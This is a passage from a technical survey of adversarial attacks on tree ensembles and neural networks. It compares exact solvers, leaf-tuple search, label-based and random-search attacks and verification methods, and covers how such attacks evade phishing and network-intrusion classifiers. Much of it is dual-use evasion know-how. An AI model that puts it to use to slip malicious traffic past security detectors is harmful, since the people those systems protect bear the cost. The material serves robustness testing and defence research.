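The weights in the first line encode distance. If all three conditions hold, the feature does not have to move and the sum is 0. If only the last two hold, the feature must pass 0.52 and the sum is 0.02. The second line allows at most one condition to hold, and because of the ordering it has to be the third. That gives a distance of 0.05, the minimum found earlier by inspection. At exactly 0.55 the forest still outputs A, so the program must add a small step to pass the threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues use 0.0001.

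With many features, the program adds up the absolute changes to the features for the l1 norm, or their squares for l2. For l-infinity, it minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as the absolute change to every feature.

### Why the exact answer can take very long

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a tree ensemble ever gives a positive score is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do this efficiently for every ensemble. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses like "a or not b or c".

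The reduction from 3-SAT uses one tree per clause. With m clauses, each tree outputs 1 if its clause holds and −m if it fails. The total is m if every clause holds, and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause fails. The score is therefore positive exactly when the chosen values satisfy every clause, so a method that could always find a positive score when one exists could also solve 3-SAT.

This describes the worst case, and trained ensembles can be much easier to solve. The solver found exact distances for a boosted model of 1,000 trees of depth 4 that separates the digits 2 and 6, but not for a version that Kantchelian and colleagues had hardened. In each of 1,000 training rounds, they had altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to lower the margin, then added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. The solver was still searching after a day on a six-core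 machine, so for this model they reported the best change it had found within an hour, which is only an upper bound on the smallest change.

Hardening protected the model against a few large pixel changes, but it had the side effect of making the model more sensitive to many small ones. An attacker had to change more pixels to fool the hardened model than any other model in the study, but needed smaller changes, measured in l1, l2 or l-infinity, than for the ordinary boosted trees.

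### Moving one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues gave up the guarantee of an exact answer in exchange for speed. Their attack describes an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and works back toward the original:

1. Find the trees whose leaf boxes have a wall at the current point. Only a change of leaf in one of these trees can bring the point closer.
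2. For each such tree, list the other leaves that overlap with the current leaves of all the remaining trees.
3. Among the resulting boxes that the model still misclassifies, move to the one nearest the original.

The attack stops when changing the leaf in any single tree would not improve the result. It runs from 20 random starting points and keeps the best result. Each step takes little compute, because swapping one leaf changes the ensemble's score by the difference between two stored numbers. On boosted trees for MNIST, with 400 trees considered for each image, a step examined about 368 candidates on average and a run took about 159 steps.

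A variation on the toy forest shows the leaf-tuple attack's advantage over a search that makes small moves. Suppose the original is again at 0.50 and, with all the other trees held fixed, one tree makes the ensemble wrong between 0.53 and 0.55, right between 0.55 and 0.60, and wrong again above 0.60. An attack that has reached a point just above 0.60 and tries slightly smaller values gets the correct class every time, so it stops at a distance of 0.10. The leaf-tuple attack lists the tree's other leaves, finds the one between 0.53 and 0.55, and moves directly to it, reducing the distance to 0.03.

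Corners in the decision boundary cause similar traps when there are several features. Zhang and colleagues give a two-feature example in which a walk along the boundary would first have to move away from the original input to get round a corner, which an attack that accepts only improvements never does.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, measured how much such traps matter by running Sign-OPT, a boundary-following attack described below, on one MNIST image from many random starting directions. The final l2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 against a neural network and from 0.5 to 1.5 against boosted trees, where one run could end three times as far from the original image as another.

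The leaf-tuple attack can get stuck too, when two trees would have to change leaves together. Without random restarts, it reached an average l2 distance of 0.108 on MNIST. The first section's search, which can jump to any leaf of a tree, reached 0.081 but took 23 times as long.

### What an attacker can do with labels or scores

A black-box attacker cannot list leaves. With labels alone, one option is the method in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. For an original input x and a direction θ, it defines

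g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which the model misclassifies x + λθ/|θ|

The attack measures g by stepping outward until the label changes, then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the change. In the toy forest, the attack starts at 0.50 and moves in steps of 0.03, getting label A at 0.53 and B at 0.56. Halving then gives A at 0.545, B at 0.5525 and A at 0.54875, narrowing the interval around the threshold at 0.55. The attack then measures g in 20 slightly different directions, estimates the slope of g from the differences, and turns toward directions where g is smaller.

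The method needs many queries because each measurement of g takes its own series of them. On boosted trees with 98.09% accuracy on MNIST, it reached an average l2 distance of 0.611 after about 5,100 queries and 0.551 after about 32,200, a reduction of only 10% for six times as many queries. Longer runs helped more on HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 features, where the distance fell from 0.346 to 0.170. The method's convergence guarantee assumes a smooth boundary, but a tree ensemble's boundary has corners and gaps.

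*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of queries by testing only whether the boundary is nearer in a new direction. The attack goes the same distance as before in that direction and queries the model once. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is nearer in the new direction, and if the model is right, the boundary is farther away. The attack does this for many random directions, gives each a plus or minus sign based on the result, and averages them to decide how to change direction. On neural networks, this took five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

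HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright published in 2019, also works from labels. It keeps a point on the boundary and queries random points around it. It estimates which way the boundary faces by averaging the directions that lead to a wrong class and subtracting those that lead to the right one. Then it steps deeper into the wrong class and returns to the boundary along the line toward the original input.

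The Cube attack uses class scores and does not estimate gradients. It comes from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, by Maksym Andriushchenko and Matthias Hein, who wanted an attack fast enough to use during training. It picks a few features at random, moves each up or down by the full amount allowed, and keeps the change if the margin falls. In l-infinity, the allowed inputs form a cube around the original, and the attack tries only the corners. It would miss a misclassified region that crosses the inside of the cube without touching a corner. Andriushchenko and Hein consider such a region unlikely when the cube is small.

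### How far each attack overshoots

Zhang and colleagues compared these attacks with the exact program. The table gives the average l-infinity distance for MNIST on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, where one grey level is about 0.004. The running time per image is in brackets. The boosted models have 200 trees per digit, and the forest is a separate model with 90.7% accuracy.

| Attack | Information used | Standard boosted trees | Robustly trained boosted trees | Random forest |
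|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | label | 0.195 (3.7 s) | 0.513 (3.9 s) | not tested |
| HopSkipJump | label | 0.117 (28.7 s) | 0.389 (1.7 s) | not tested |
| Cube | scores | 0.056 (4.4 s) | 0.296 (4.0 s) | 0.017 (2.0 s) |
| Leaf-tuple | whole model | 0.029 (0.24 s) | 0.290 (0.23 s) | 0.010 (0.06 s) |
| Exact program | whole model | 0.014 (375 s) | 0.270 (20 min) | 0.009 (21 s) |

On the standard boosted trees, the smallest change that changes the classifier's answer is less than four grey levels on average. Cube found changes four times that size, HopSkipJump eight times and Sign-OPT fourteen times. A tester who used only HopSkipJump would conclude that an attacker needs a change of about 30 grey levels.

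The ratios are approximate. The solver is so slow that the exact averages for the boosted models come from fewer images than the others. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the label-based attacks, which began from one starting point while Cube and the leaf-tuple attack had 20. HopSkipJump's time of 28.7 seconds is unreliable because Zhang and colleagues note that it fluctuated, and their introduction gives 1.8 seconds for the same test.

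The robustly trained model uses the method of Chen and colleagues, which chooses each split by how well it holds up when nearby points move. Its average minimum distance is 0.270, compared with 0.014 for the standard model, and Cube comes within about 10% of it. A likely reason is that robust training moves thresholds away from the black and white values that most pixels have. If every useful change has to be large, an attack gains little by finding the ideal combination of pixels. On the standard model, some thresholds are very close to the input and others are far away, so the choice of pixels matters a great deal.

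This agreement holds only for l-infinity. In l2, the exact distance for the same robust model is 0.670. Cube finds examples at twice that distance, although it was not designed for l2, while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT find examples at about four and a half times that distance.

On the random forest, the exact smallest change averages 0.009, or a little over two grey levels, and Cube needs a little over four. The 2017 attack started with changes of about three grey levels at most, so it may have come fairly close by this measure, though not in l2. The two forests are different models, so the comparison is rough.

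Cube's results also vary with the data. On three standard boosted models with 22 to 54 features, its l-infinity distances were 13% to 29% above the minimum. On four with 254 or 784 features, they were two to four times the minimum. More features give a random search more combinations to try, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because Cube also did badly on a medical dataset with only ten features.

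The ranking reverses on that dataset, breast-cancer. The exact smallest change averages 0.222 for the standard boosted trees. The label-based attacks HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT averaged 0.256 and 0.258, while Cube averaged 0.530. On the robust model, both label-based attacks came within about 1% of the exact average of 0.401, while Cube averaged 0.888. Zhang and colleagues call Cube unreliable on such data but don't explain why.

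This may be because the model has only four trees, so the margin takes few different values and most random changes leave it the same. Another possible reason is that the smallest successful change covers more than a fifth of a feature's range, so the cube is no longer small and a search of its corners can miss a good region inside. A tester can avoid depending on either Cube or a label-based attack by running both and keeping the smaller distance for each input.

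### The effect on robust accuracy

Many robustness tests report robust accuracy at a fixed limit on the size of the change instead of an average distance. An attack that overshoots the minimum distance can greatly overstate this accuracy. If an attack always finds a distance c times the minimum, it succeeds within a limit ε only when the minimum is at most ε/c. The robust accuracy it measures at ε is therefore the model's true robust accuracy at ε/c.

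For example, suppose the model classifies every original correctly and the minimum distances are spread evenly between zero and twice their average. If the limit equals the average minimum distance, the true robust accuracy is 50%. With the ratios from the MNIST results, the attacks would give the following figures.

| Attack | Standard boosted trees, limit 0.014 | Robustly trained boosted trees, limit 0.270 |
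|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 50% | 50% |
| Leaf-tuple | 76% | 53% |
| Cube | 88% | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | 94% | 65% |
| Sign-OPT | 96% | 74% |

Real distances are not spread so evenly, and no attack overshoots by the same factor every time. But the calculation shows how two models that are equally robust at their respective limits can get very different scores from the same attack. In a black-box test, one would score 88% and the other 54%, and the model trained without any defence would get the better score.

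Xiao and colleagues measured a similar effect. On boosted trees for MNIST, a single run of the direction-search attack failed to find a change of l2 size below 0.8 for 51% of the images. Their own method starts many searches, regularly drops the worst ones, and replaces them with new directions similar to the best so far. On the same model, it failed for 21% of the images. On HIGGS, with a limit of 0.15, the failure rate fell from 48% to 19%. However, in their tests on a neural network, the method used about ten times as many queries as a single run.

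Results for the same attack can differ between papers. Xiao and colleagues report an average distance of 0.952 for the single run on MNIST, while the original paper reported about 0.55 for boosted trees with the same settings and accuracy. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from the choice of images or starting directions.

### No evolution strategy in the comparison

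Zhang and colleagues did not test a full evolution strategy. The closest method they tested was Cube, which Andriushchenko and Hein based on a (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. Cube does not rank or average a group of candidates, so its results are weak evidence of how CMA-ES or LM-MA-ES would have performed.

No later comparison on tree ensembles seems to have filled this gap. The nearest is *EvolBA* (2024), which runs CMA-ES using only the classifier's predicted labels. It found smaller changes than HopSkipJump, but it attacked image classifiers rather than trees. The missing experiment would take little compute. Zhang and colleagues published their code, and the exact solver took 21 seconds per image on their forest. At that speed, computing exact distances for 100 images would take about 35 minutes, and an evolution strategy could then run on the same images.

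### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Verification gives a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance, which an attack cannot do. The simplest method treats each tree separately. For a given limit on the perturbation, it finds the worst leaf each tree can reach and adds up the outputs. If the total still favours the correct class, no adversarial example exists within the limit. In the toy forest, a limit of 0.04 lets the feature reach 0.54, where only the first tree can switch its vote, so the margin is at least 1/3.

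This bound can be too pessimistic, because there may be no input that reaches the worst leaf of every tree. It is still useful for training. Andriushchenko and Hein built boosted trees to minimise a loss based on it, and *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* reports a robust test error of 12.5% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.3.

Hongge Chen and others tightened the bound in 2019 by merging trees into groups and keeping only combinations of leaves that overlap. Zhang and colleagues ran this method on the standard boosted trees and got an average lower bound of 0.011 in about nine seconds per image. The exact value, 0.014, lies between this and the leaf-tuple attack's upper bound of 0.029, and computing both bounds takes a small fraction of the solver's running time. The range is much wider in l2, where the lower bound was 0.013 and the exact value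 0.043.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced a faster search called Veritas, which builds a combination of leaves one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it adds up the outputs of the chosen leaves and, for every remaining tree, the highest output among the leaves that still overlap with them. No attack that completes the combination can exceed this total. Veritas always extends the combination with the highest total. If the search runs out of time, that total is still an upper bound on the wrong class's advantage, and if it is below zero, the input is safe within the limit. A second mode gives less weight to the remaining trees, so it completes combinations sooner and yields actual adversarial examples.

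On a boosted model for MNIST with 50 trees of depth 5, Veritas proved its distance optimal in 99% of 1,260 searches. Pixel values are whole numbers, so it only had to find an adversarial example at one size and rule out any at a slightly smaller size, with a single whole number between the two. It reached the older merging method's best bound faster in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. Devos and colleagues then tested Veritas on a harder task, finding the highest output of ensembles of up to 500 trees and depth 8 over a large region of inputs. Many of those searches ended with a range instead of an exact answer.

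A tester usually has to attack many inputs to the same model. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) found that these attacks repeatedly change the same few features. In 10,000 adversarial examples for MNIST, fewer than 10% of the pixels changed in more than 5% of the examples. The paper's method holds the other features fixed, removes the branches the input can no longer reach, and solves this smaller problem first. If that fails, it searches the full ensemble, so it still finds an adversarial example whenever the full search would. This sped up both the integer program and Veritas by a factor of 7.7 on average and up to 35. A black-box attacker might also save queries by focusing on the features that changed in earlier successful attacks.

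Exact methods are still slow on large models. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls the integer program the strongest white-box attack but says it can take up to an hour per example, which is too slow to use in training. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it took 52 minutes per input on a HIGGS model with 300 trees of depth 8.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured this growth with a free solver on a single processor core. They used tabular datasets, including credit and fraud data, and forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. Verification time rose steeply with the number and depth of the trees. But once a forest had enough trees, adding more hardly affected the size of the change needed to fool 10% of the correctly classified inputs. On the harder datasets, a forest with a tenth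 of the trees gave an estimate of this change 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. The smaller forest's trees have to be about as deep as the final model's, because deeper trees were usually easier to fool on these datasets.

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) analyse other properties of tree ensembles, such as their sensitivity to particular features.

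Robust training can make exact verification slower. Gerlach and colleagues found that the training methods with the best robustness for their training time typically produced models that took long to verify. On MNIST, the exact program took about three times as long on the robust boosted trees as on the standard ones, but Cube was far more accurate on the robust model. A black-box search can therefore give a useful estimate on some models where an exact answer takes long to compute. To know whether a given model is one of them, a tester needs exact distances for at least a sample of inputs.

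## Security classifiers in 2026: estimated gradients against random search

People mostly use tree ensembles on tables of measurements, such as the byte counts and ports of network connections. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) attacked random forests and boosted trees on four such tables from computer security. Against the same boosted trees, an attack that estimates gradients found almost no adversarial examples, while a random search found them for most inputs.

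### Four datasets and one score

The first dataset describes 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages, with 48 features each. The other three contain network traffic: UNSW-NB15 (43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (10) and HIKARI-2021 (83), which covers encrypted connections. Every model classifies its inputs as harmless or malicious. The boosted trees come from the XGBoost library. On the phishing data and UNSW-NB15, each ensemble has 200 trees, with a maximum depth of 12 in the forests and 6 in XGBoost. On the other two datasets, each ensemble has 100 trees, with maximum depths of 8 and 5 respectively.

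Rajhans and Khawarey standardised every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The attacker could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They summarise each test with the Robustness Index, which they took from their earlier study of neural networks, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026). It is the average accuracy under attack over all allowed sizes of change:

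RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max = 0.30

In practice, the index is calculated from accuracy at ten equally spaced perturbation sizes, including zero. If an attack never succeeds, the index equals the model's ordinary accuracy. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the index is 0.5. Because unperturbed inputs count, a model that fails completely at the smallest nonzero perturbation still scores about 0.05.

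### How ZOO and Square Attack search

ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, is the attack from the first section that measures slopes one feature at a time. In the original version, Chen and colleagues minimise

|x − x₀|² + c f(x)

where x₀ is the original input, f is a margin computed from the logarithms of the class probabilities, and c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong answer. They pick features at random, estimate each slope with a two-sided difference, and update the features with Adam, a rule that scales each step by the feature's recent gradients. They tested only neural networks but wrote that the method could in principle attack other classifiers.

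Rajhans and Khawarey used a simpler version with a one-sided difference. For feature j, the estimated slope is

[L(x + δeⱼ) − L(x)] / δ

where L is a loss that rises as the model becomes less sure of the correct class, δ is the width of the difference, and eⱼ changes only feature j. The attack then moves each feature up or down according to the sign of its slope, and repeats this for 20 steps.

Square Attack was designed for images by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. It begins by making thin vertical stripes of the image brighter or darker by ε. Then it repeats three steps:

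1. Pick a square at a random position and set its pixels to their original values plus ε or minus ε.
2. Query the model and keep the change if the margin falls.
3. Shrink the squares according to a fixed schedule.

This is random search, which Andriushchenko and colleagues trace to Leonard Rastrigin's work in 1963. It is closely related to the (1+1) evolution strategy and learns no covariance matrix. Its results, like those of Cube in the previous section, are therefore weak evidence of how CMA-ES would perform.

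Square perturbations suit images because convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers, process small patches of neighbouring pixels. In a table, two features are neighbours only because someone put their columns side by side. Rajhans and Khawarey mention "random square-shaped perturbations" but don't explain how they applied them to a row. If a "square" is a block of adjacent columns, reordering the columns could change the result. If it is a random set of columns, the attack is nearly the same as Cube.

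The attack started by changing half of the features. If it also kept the published schedule, scaled down to 150 queries, the share changed would fall to about 3% after 15 queries. For most of the run, the attack would then change only one or two of the 48 phishing features at a time.

### Random search did better on every model

The table gives the Robustness Index for each attack. HopSkipJump, which follows the boundary between classes, uses only predicted labels.

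| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
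| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

On the phishing model, ZOO barely reduces XGBoost's accuracy, but Square Attack brings its average accuracy down to 36%. A tester who ran only ZOO would miss this weakness. Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison with five random seeds, each changing the training data, the model and the test sample together. The average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost ranged from 0.534 to 0.575 across the datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035, so variation between seeds cannot explain it.

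ZOO had the larger query budget, so more queries do not explain the difference either. Each of its 20 steps takes one query per feature and one for the current point. For each size of change, that is 20 × 49 = 980 queries on the phishing data, 880 on UNSW-NB15, 220 on NF-ToN-IoT and 1,680 on HIKARI-2021. Square Attack had 150 on every dataset. HopSkipJump used eight rounds of 20 samples, plus the queries needed to locate the boundary.

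Under Square Attack, the forest did much better than XGBoost on the phishing data but worse on UNSW-NB15, where the forest's accuracy fell almost to zero for changes above 0.167. The results therefore do not show that either kind of ensemble is generally more robust.

Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that the number of features explains some of the other differences, but it cannot by itself account for the results of either ZOO or HopSkipJump. ZOO did better against the forest on NF-ToN-IoT, with 10 features, than on the phishing data or UNSW-NB15, and they propose that its estimates are more accurate when there are fewer features. But it did slightly better still on HIKARI-2021, which has 83. They also argue that HopSkipJump struggles when there are many features, yet against the phishing forest, with 48 features, it came within 0.012 of Square Attack.

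### How far the scores are from the truth

Square Attack's scores are only upper bounds, and nobody has computed the exact minimum adversarial distances for these models. Computing them for even a small sample would show how many adversarial examples Square Attack missed. Rajhans and Khawarey tested 300 inputs per model, or 120 for HopSkipJump, which gives standard errors of about 3 and 4.6 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. These errors are small compared with the gap between ZOO and Square Attack but larger than several of the differences between Square Attack and HopSkipJump.

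The near-perfect accuracies on NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021 are also reason for caution. For NF-ToN-IoT, Rajhans and Khawarey warn that some features may reveal the label almost directly.

The attacks could also produce impossible records, such as a byte count that does not fit the number of packets. A real attacker could not use some of these changes, because the traffic has to work. A stronger search would lower the index and a ban on impossible records would raise it, so for a real attacker the index is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

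### Is ZOO's failure intrinsic?

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that ZOO's failure on XGBoost is "intrinsic to the piecewise-constant prediction surface". To test this, they raised the share of features the attack measured from 12% to 100%, and XGBoost's index on the phishing data stayed at 0.970. They then raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, and the index stayed at 0.920 on a sample of 50 inputs. An index of 0.920 is 46 out of 50, the value it would have if no prediction changed at any size.

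Neither experiment changed δ, the width of the difference, and the paper does not give its value. If the width is too small to reach the next threshold, measuring more features or repeating the measurement mostly produces more zeros. In the toy forest from the first section, the estimated slope was zero with a width of 0.0001 but nonzero with a width of 0.03.

Other implementations use much wider differences. The documentation for Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* lists a default of 0.2, 2,000 times the original value. For standardised features, a natural test would be to set δ equal to ε, so that the attack measures the effect of the largest change it may make to each feature. It could still miss changes that work only when made to several features together. But if it succeeded, the narrow difference would have caused the earlier failure, rather than the steps in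 the classifier's output.

The results contain some evidence against the strong version of the claim. A random forest is also piecewise constant, yet ZOO worked to some extent on all four forests. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to averaging, which makes the forest's output smoother. The forests can also have many more thresholds, which makes a short step more likely to cross one. On the phishing data, 200 trees of depth 12 can have up to 819,200 leaves, compared with 12,800 for 200 trees of depth 6. On UNSW-NB15, ZOO also improved against XGBoost when it measured more features, and the index fell from 0.964 to 0.852.

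HopSkipJump's results support the same conclusion. The attack estimates a direction from random samples around a point on the decision boundary, where some samples fall on each side. It succeeds on XGBoost, so estimation can evidently work on these models when the samples straddle a jump in the output. Rajhans and Khawarey instead take that success as a sign that the problem lies in gradient estimation.

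### A one-sided difference can miss a wall

The direction of the difference may matter as much as its width. In recent versions, XGBoost's default training method places thresholds at values that occur in the training data, and an input goes left only if its value is strictly below the threshold. If a feature is either 0 or 1 and the threshold is 1, an input with the value 1 goes right. Any decrease sends it left, but an increase has no effect. A one-sided difference that only increases features would therefore be zero, while the original two-sided difference would capture the jump even with a width of 0.0001.

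This explanation is a hypothesis, because Rajhans and Khawarey report neither the thresholds nor how they were chosen. It would, however, explain how Square Attack reduced XGBoost's index to 0.362 on the phishing data, whose features they describe as binary or ternary. After standardisation, the two values of a binary feature are at least two standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them would be at least one standard deviation from either value, and a change of 0.3 could not reach it. The thresholds may have been right next to the data, or the attack may have used features with many possible values, such as the length of the web address. Forests built with scikit-learn have halfway thresholds, and the phishing forest was far more robust than XGBoost.

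The study's SHAP measurements also fit this account. SHAP values divide a model's prediction among its features so that an analyst can see what caused an alert, and Rajhans and Khawarey tracked how attacks change these values. Their Explainability Stability Index is 1 minus the ratio of the average change across all perturbation sizes to the change at the largest size. XGBoost on HIKARI-2021 scored 0.056 under ZOO. With ten equally spaced perturbation sizes, a model gets this score if its SHAP values shift fully at the smallest nonzero size and then stay the same.

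For a tree ensemble, these SHAP values shift only when a feature crosses a threshold. So ZOO probably pushed inputs across thresholds with changes of just 0.033 standard deviations, but almost none of those crossings changed the predicted class. An analyst could therefore see a different explanation for an alert even though the prediction was the same.

Rerunning ZOO with a two-sided difference and several widths would settle most of these questions. Rajhans and Khawarey ran a similar test on another attack, projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. It had done less damage to their neural network than a single full step. When they raised the step size from 0.005 to 0.1 on UNSW-NB15, the index fell from 0.776 to 0.674, below the 0.713 of the single-step attack. Ten steps at their usual size of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of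 the largest change they allowed. This is a simpler explanation for the attack's earlier weakness than the one they give, which is the clipping after each step.

### A second test of ZOO on XGBoost

No one seems to have repeated the study on the same data. The closest test is in Sirait and Triwinarko's *Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, which cites the study. They attacked a forest and an XGBoost model on ToN-IoT, another network traffic dataset, using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of ZOO, which estimates gradients with two-sided differences.

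On standardised features, ZOO fooled XGBoost on 80% of the inputs, with an average l-infinity change of only 0.036. It fooled the forest on 5%. This is strong evidence that a step-like output does not by itself protect XGBoost from ZOO. It also matches what the threshold hypothesis predicts, although the data and attack settings differ from the first study's. The exact percentages are uncertain, because another table in the same paper implies success rates of 95% for XGBoost and 13.5% for the forest.

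Sirait and Triwinarko nevertheless report in their abstract that both models strongly resist ZOO, with a success rate of 0%. That figure comes from a version of the attack that had to make the model classify malicious traffic as normal. They argue that this is harder than causing any error, but the models have only two classes, so any error on malicious traffic classifies it as normal and the two goals are identical. The average change to the inputs in the failed runs was exactly zero, which suggests a mistake in the setup. For example, if the attack were given the true class as its target, every input would already meet the goal and the attack would return it unchanged.

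They also tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 40 altered records, recombines the best and mutates the results for up to 100 generations. On standardised features, it fooled XGBoost every time and the forest 99.9% of the time, with changes of about 0.1. When they instead gave each category, such as a network protocol, its own column of zeros and ones and left the other features unscaled, the attack still fooled XGBoost every time but never fooled the forest.

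Sirait and Triwinarko attribute the forest's resistance to the discrete columns, but the position of the thresholds is a more specific explanation. In their scikit-learn forest, the threshold between 0 and 1 is at 0.5, too far for changes of this size to reach, whereas an XGBoost threshold at 1 is right next to every input with that value. The lack of scaling also matters, because a change of 0.1 in a raw byte count is negligible.

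### Retraining on the attack's own examples

Kantchelian and colleagues had hardened boosted trees by training them on altered images. Rajhans and Khawarey tried the same defence with examples from Square Attack. They generated examples at the full limit of 0.3, added enough to enlarge the training set by a quarter, and retrained each model.

| Model | Index under Square Attack before | After |
|---|---|---|
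| XGBoost, phishing | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| Forest, phishing | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| Forest, UNSW-NB15 | 0.184 | 0.340 |

XGBoost on the phishing data improved the most and lost only 0.1 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. On UNSW-NB15, its index rose by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. Gains under attacks not used in training suggest that the model became more robust in general.

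The phishing forest got worse after retraining. Rajhans and Khawarey think examples at the full limit were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, and they recommend tuning the size of the examples. The loss may also be partly noise. Before retraining, the same kind of forest scored 0.793 in the main experiment and 0.769 in this one, a difference half as large as the loss.

These scores all come from attacks, so they cannot show how much the true robust accuracy changed. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* offers a better check because it measures a similar defence with the exact integer program. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees on equal numbers of original inputs and Cube attack examples in each round, and compared them with ordinary trees and with trees trained to minimise a provable bound on the loss. The table shows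 exact robust accuracy for three of their eight datasets, with trees of depth 4.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training on Cube examples | Training on the provable bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 19.0% | 73.0% | 93.4% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 10.4% | 84.9% | 96.2% |
| Two kinds of traffic sign | 94.0% | 91.6% | 95.3% |

Training on attack examples increased the exact robust accuracy on seven of the eight datasets, all but the traffic signs, so the defence can work on trees. The provable method did better on all eight. Its bound covers all of the worst changes, including those an attack misses.

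Measuring robustness with Cube could also be misleading about whether retraining had helped. With trees of depth 8 on a diabetes dataset, training on Cube's adversarial examples raised the exact robust accuracy from 16.9% to 22.1%, but robust accuracy under Cube fell from 31.2% to 26.6%. The ordinary model only seemed more robust because Cube missed more adversarial examples for it than for the retrained model. The same could be true of the phishing forest.

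## Neural networks whose gradients mislead

Unlike a tree ensemble, whose gradient is zero, a neural network usually has a nonzero gradient, but following it may still not lead an attacker to a wrong answer. This problem is called gradient masking. The network looks robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. In the late 2010s, researchers published many defences that worked only in this way. Other researchers later broke most of them by repairing the gradient, and only a few by gradient-free search.

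### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines "obfuscated gradients" as gradient masking that necessarily results from a defence's design, and distinguishes three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because part of the computation changes in jumps or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, one digit per threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the code the same, just as a small change to an input usually leaves it in the same leaf of a decision tree.

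Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness, such as resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. The gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use for the next.

Gradients vanish or explode when passing through a very long computation makes them too small or too large to use. For example, before classifying an image, PixelDefend searches for a similar one that looks more like the training data, and the attacker's gradient would have to pass back through every step of that search.

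### The 2018 audit

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defences were claimed to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The tests used MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

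| Defence | Kind of gradient | Accuracy under the new attack | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 0% | smooth substitute |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered | 0% | smooth substitute, averaging |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | shattered | 5% | examples made on the unprotected network |
| Randomly switching off neurons | stochastic | 0% | averaging |
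| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 0% | averaging |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 9% | smooth substitute |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | 55% | smooth substitute |

In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the defended network normally to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the troublesome part. JPEG compression changes an image only slightly, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if it did nothing. For thermometer encoding, the substitute is a ramp that starts at each threshold. The resulting gradient is approximate, but good enough to find an adversarial example over many steps. Using the substitute to compute the output as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

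The effect was large for thermometer encoding. When each pixel could change by about 8 grey levels, the network had 50% accuracy under an attack designed by the encoding's inventors, but zero under BPDA. The inventors also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. Accuracy was then 80% under their attack but 30% under BPDA, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

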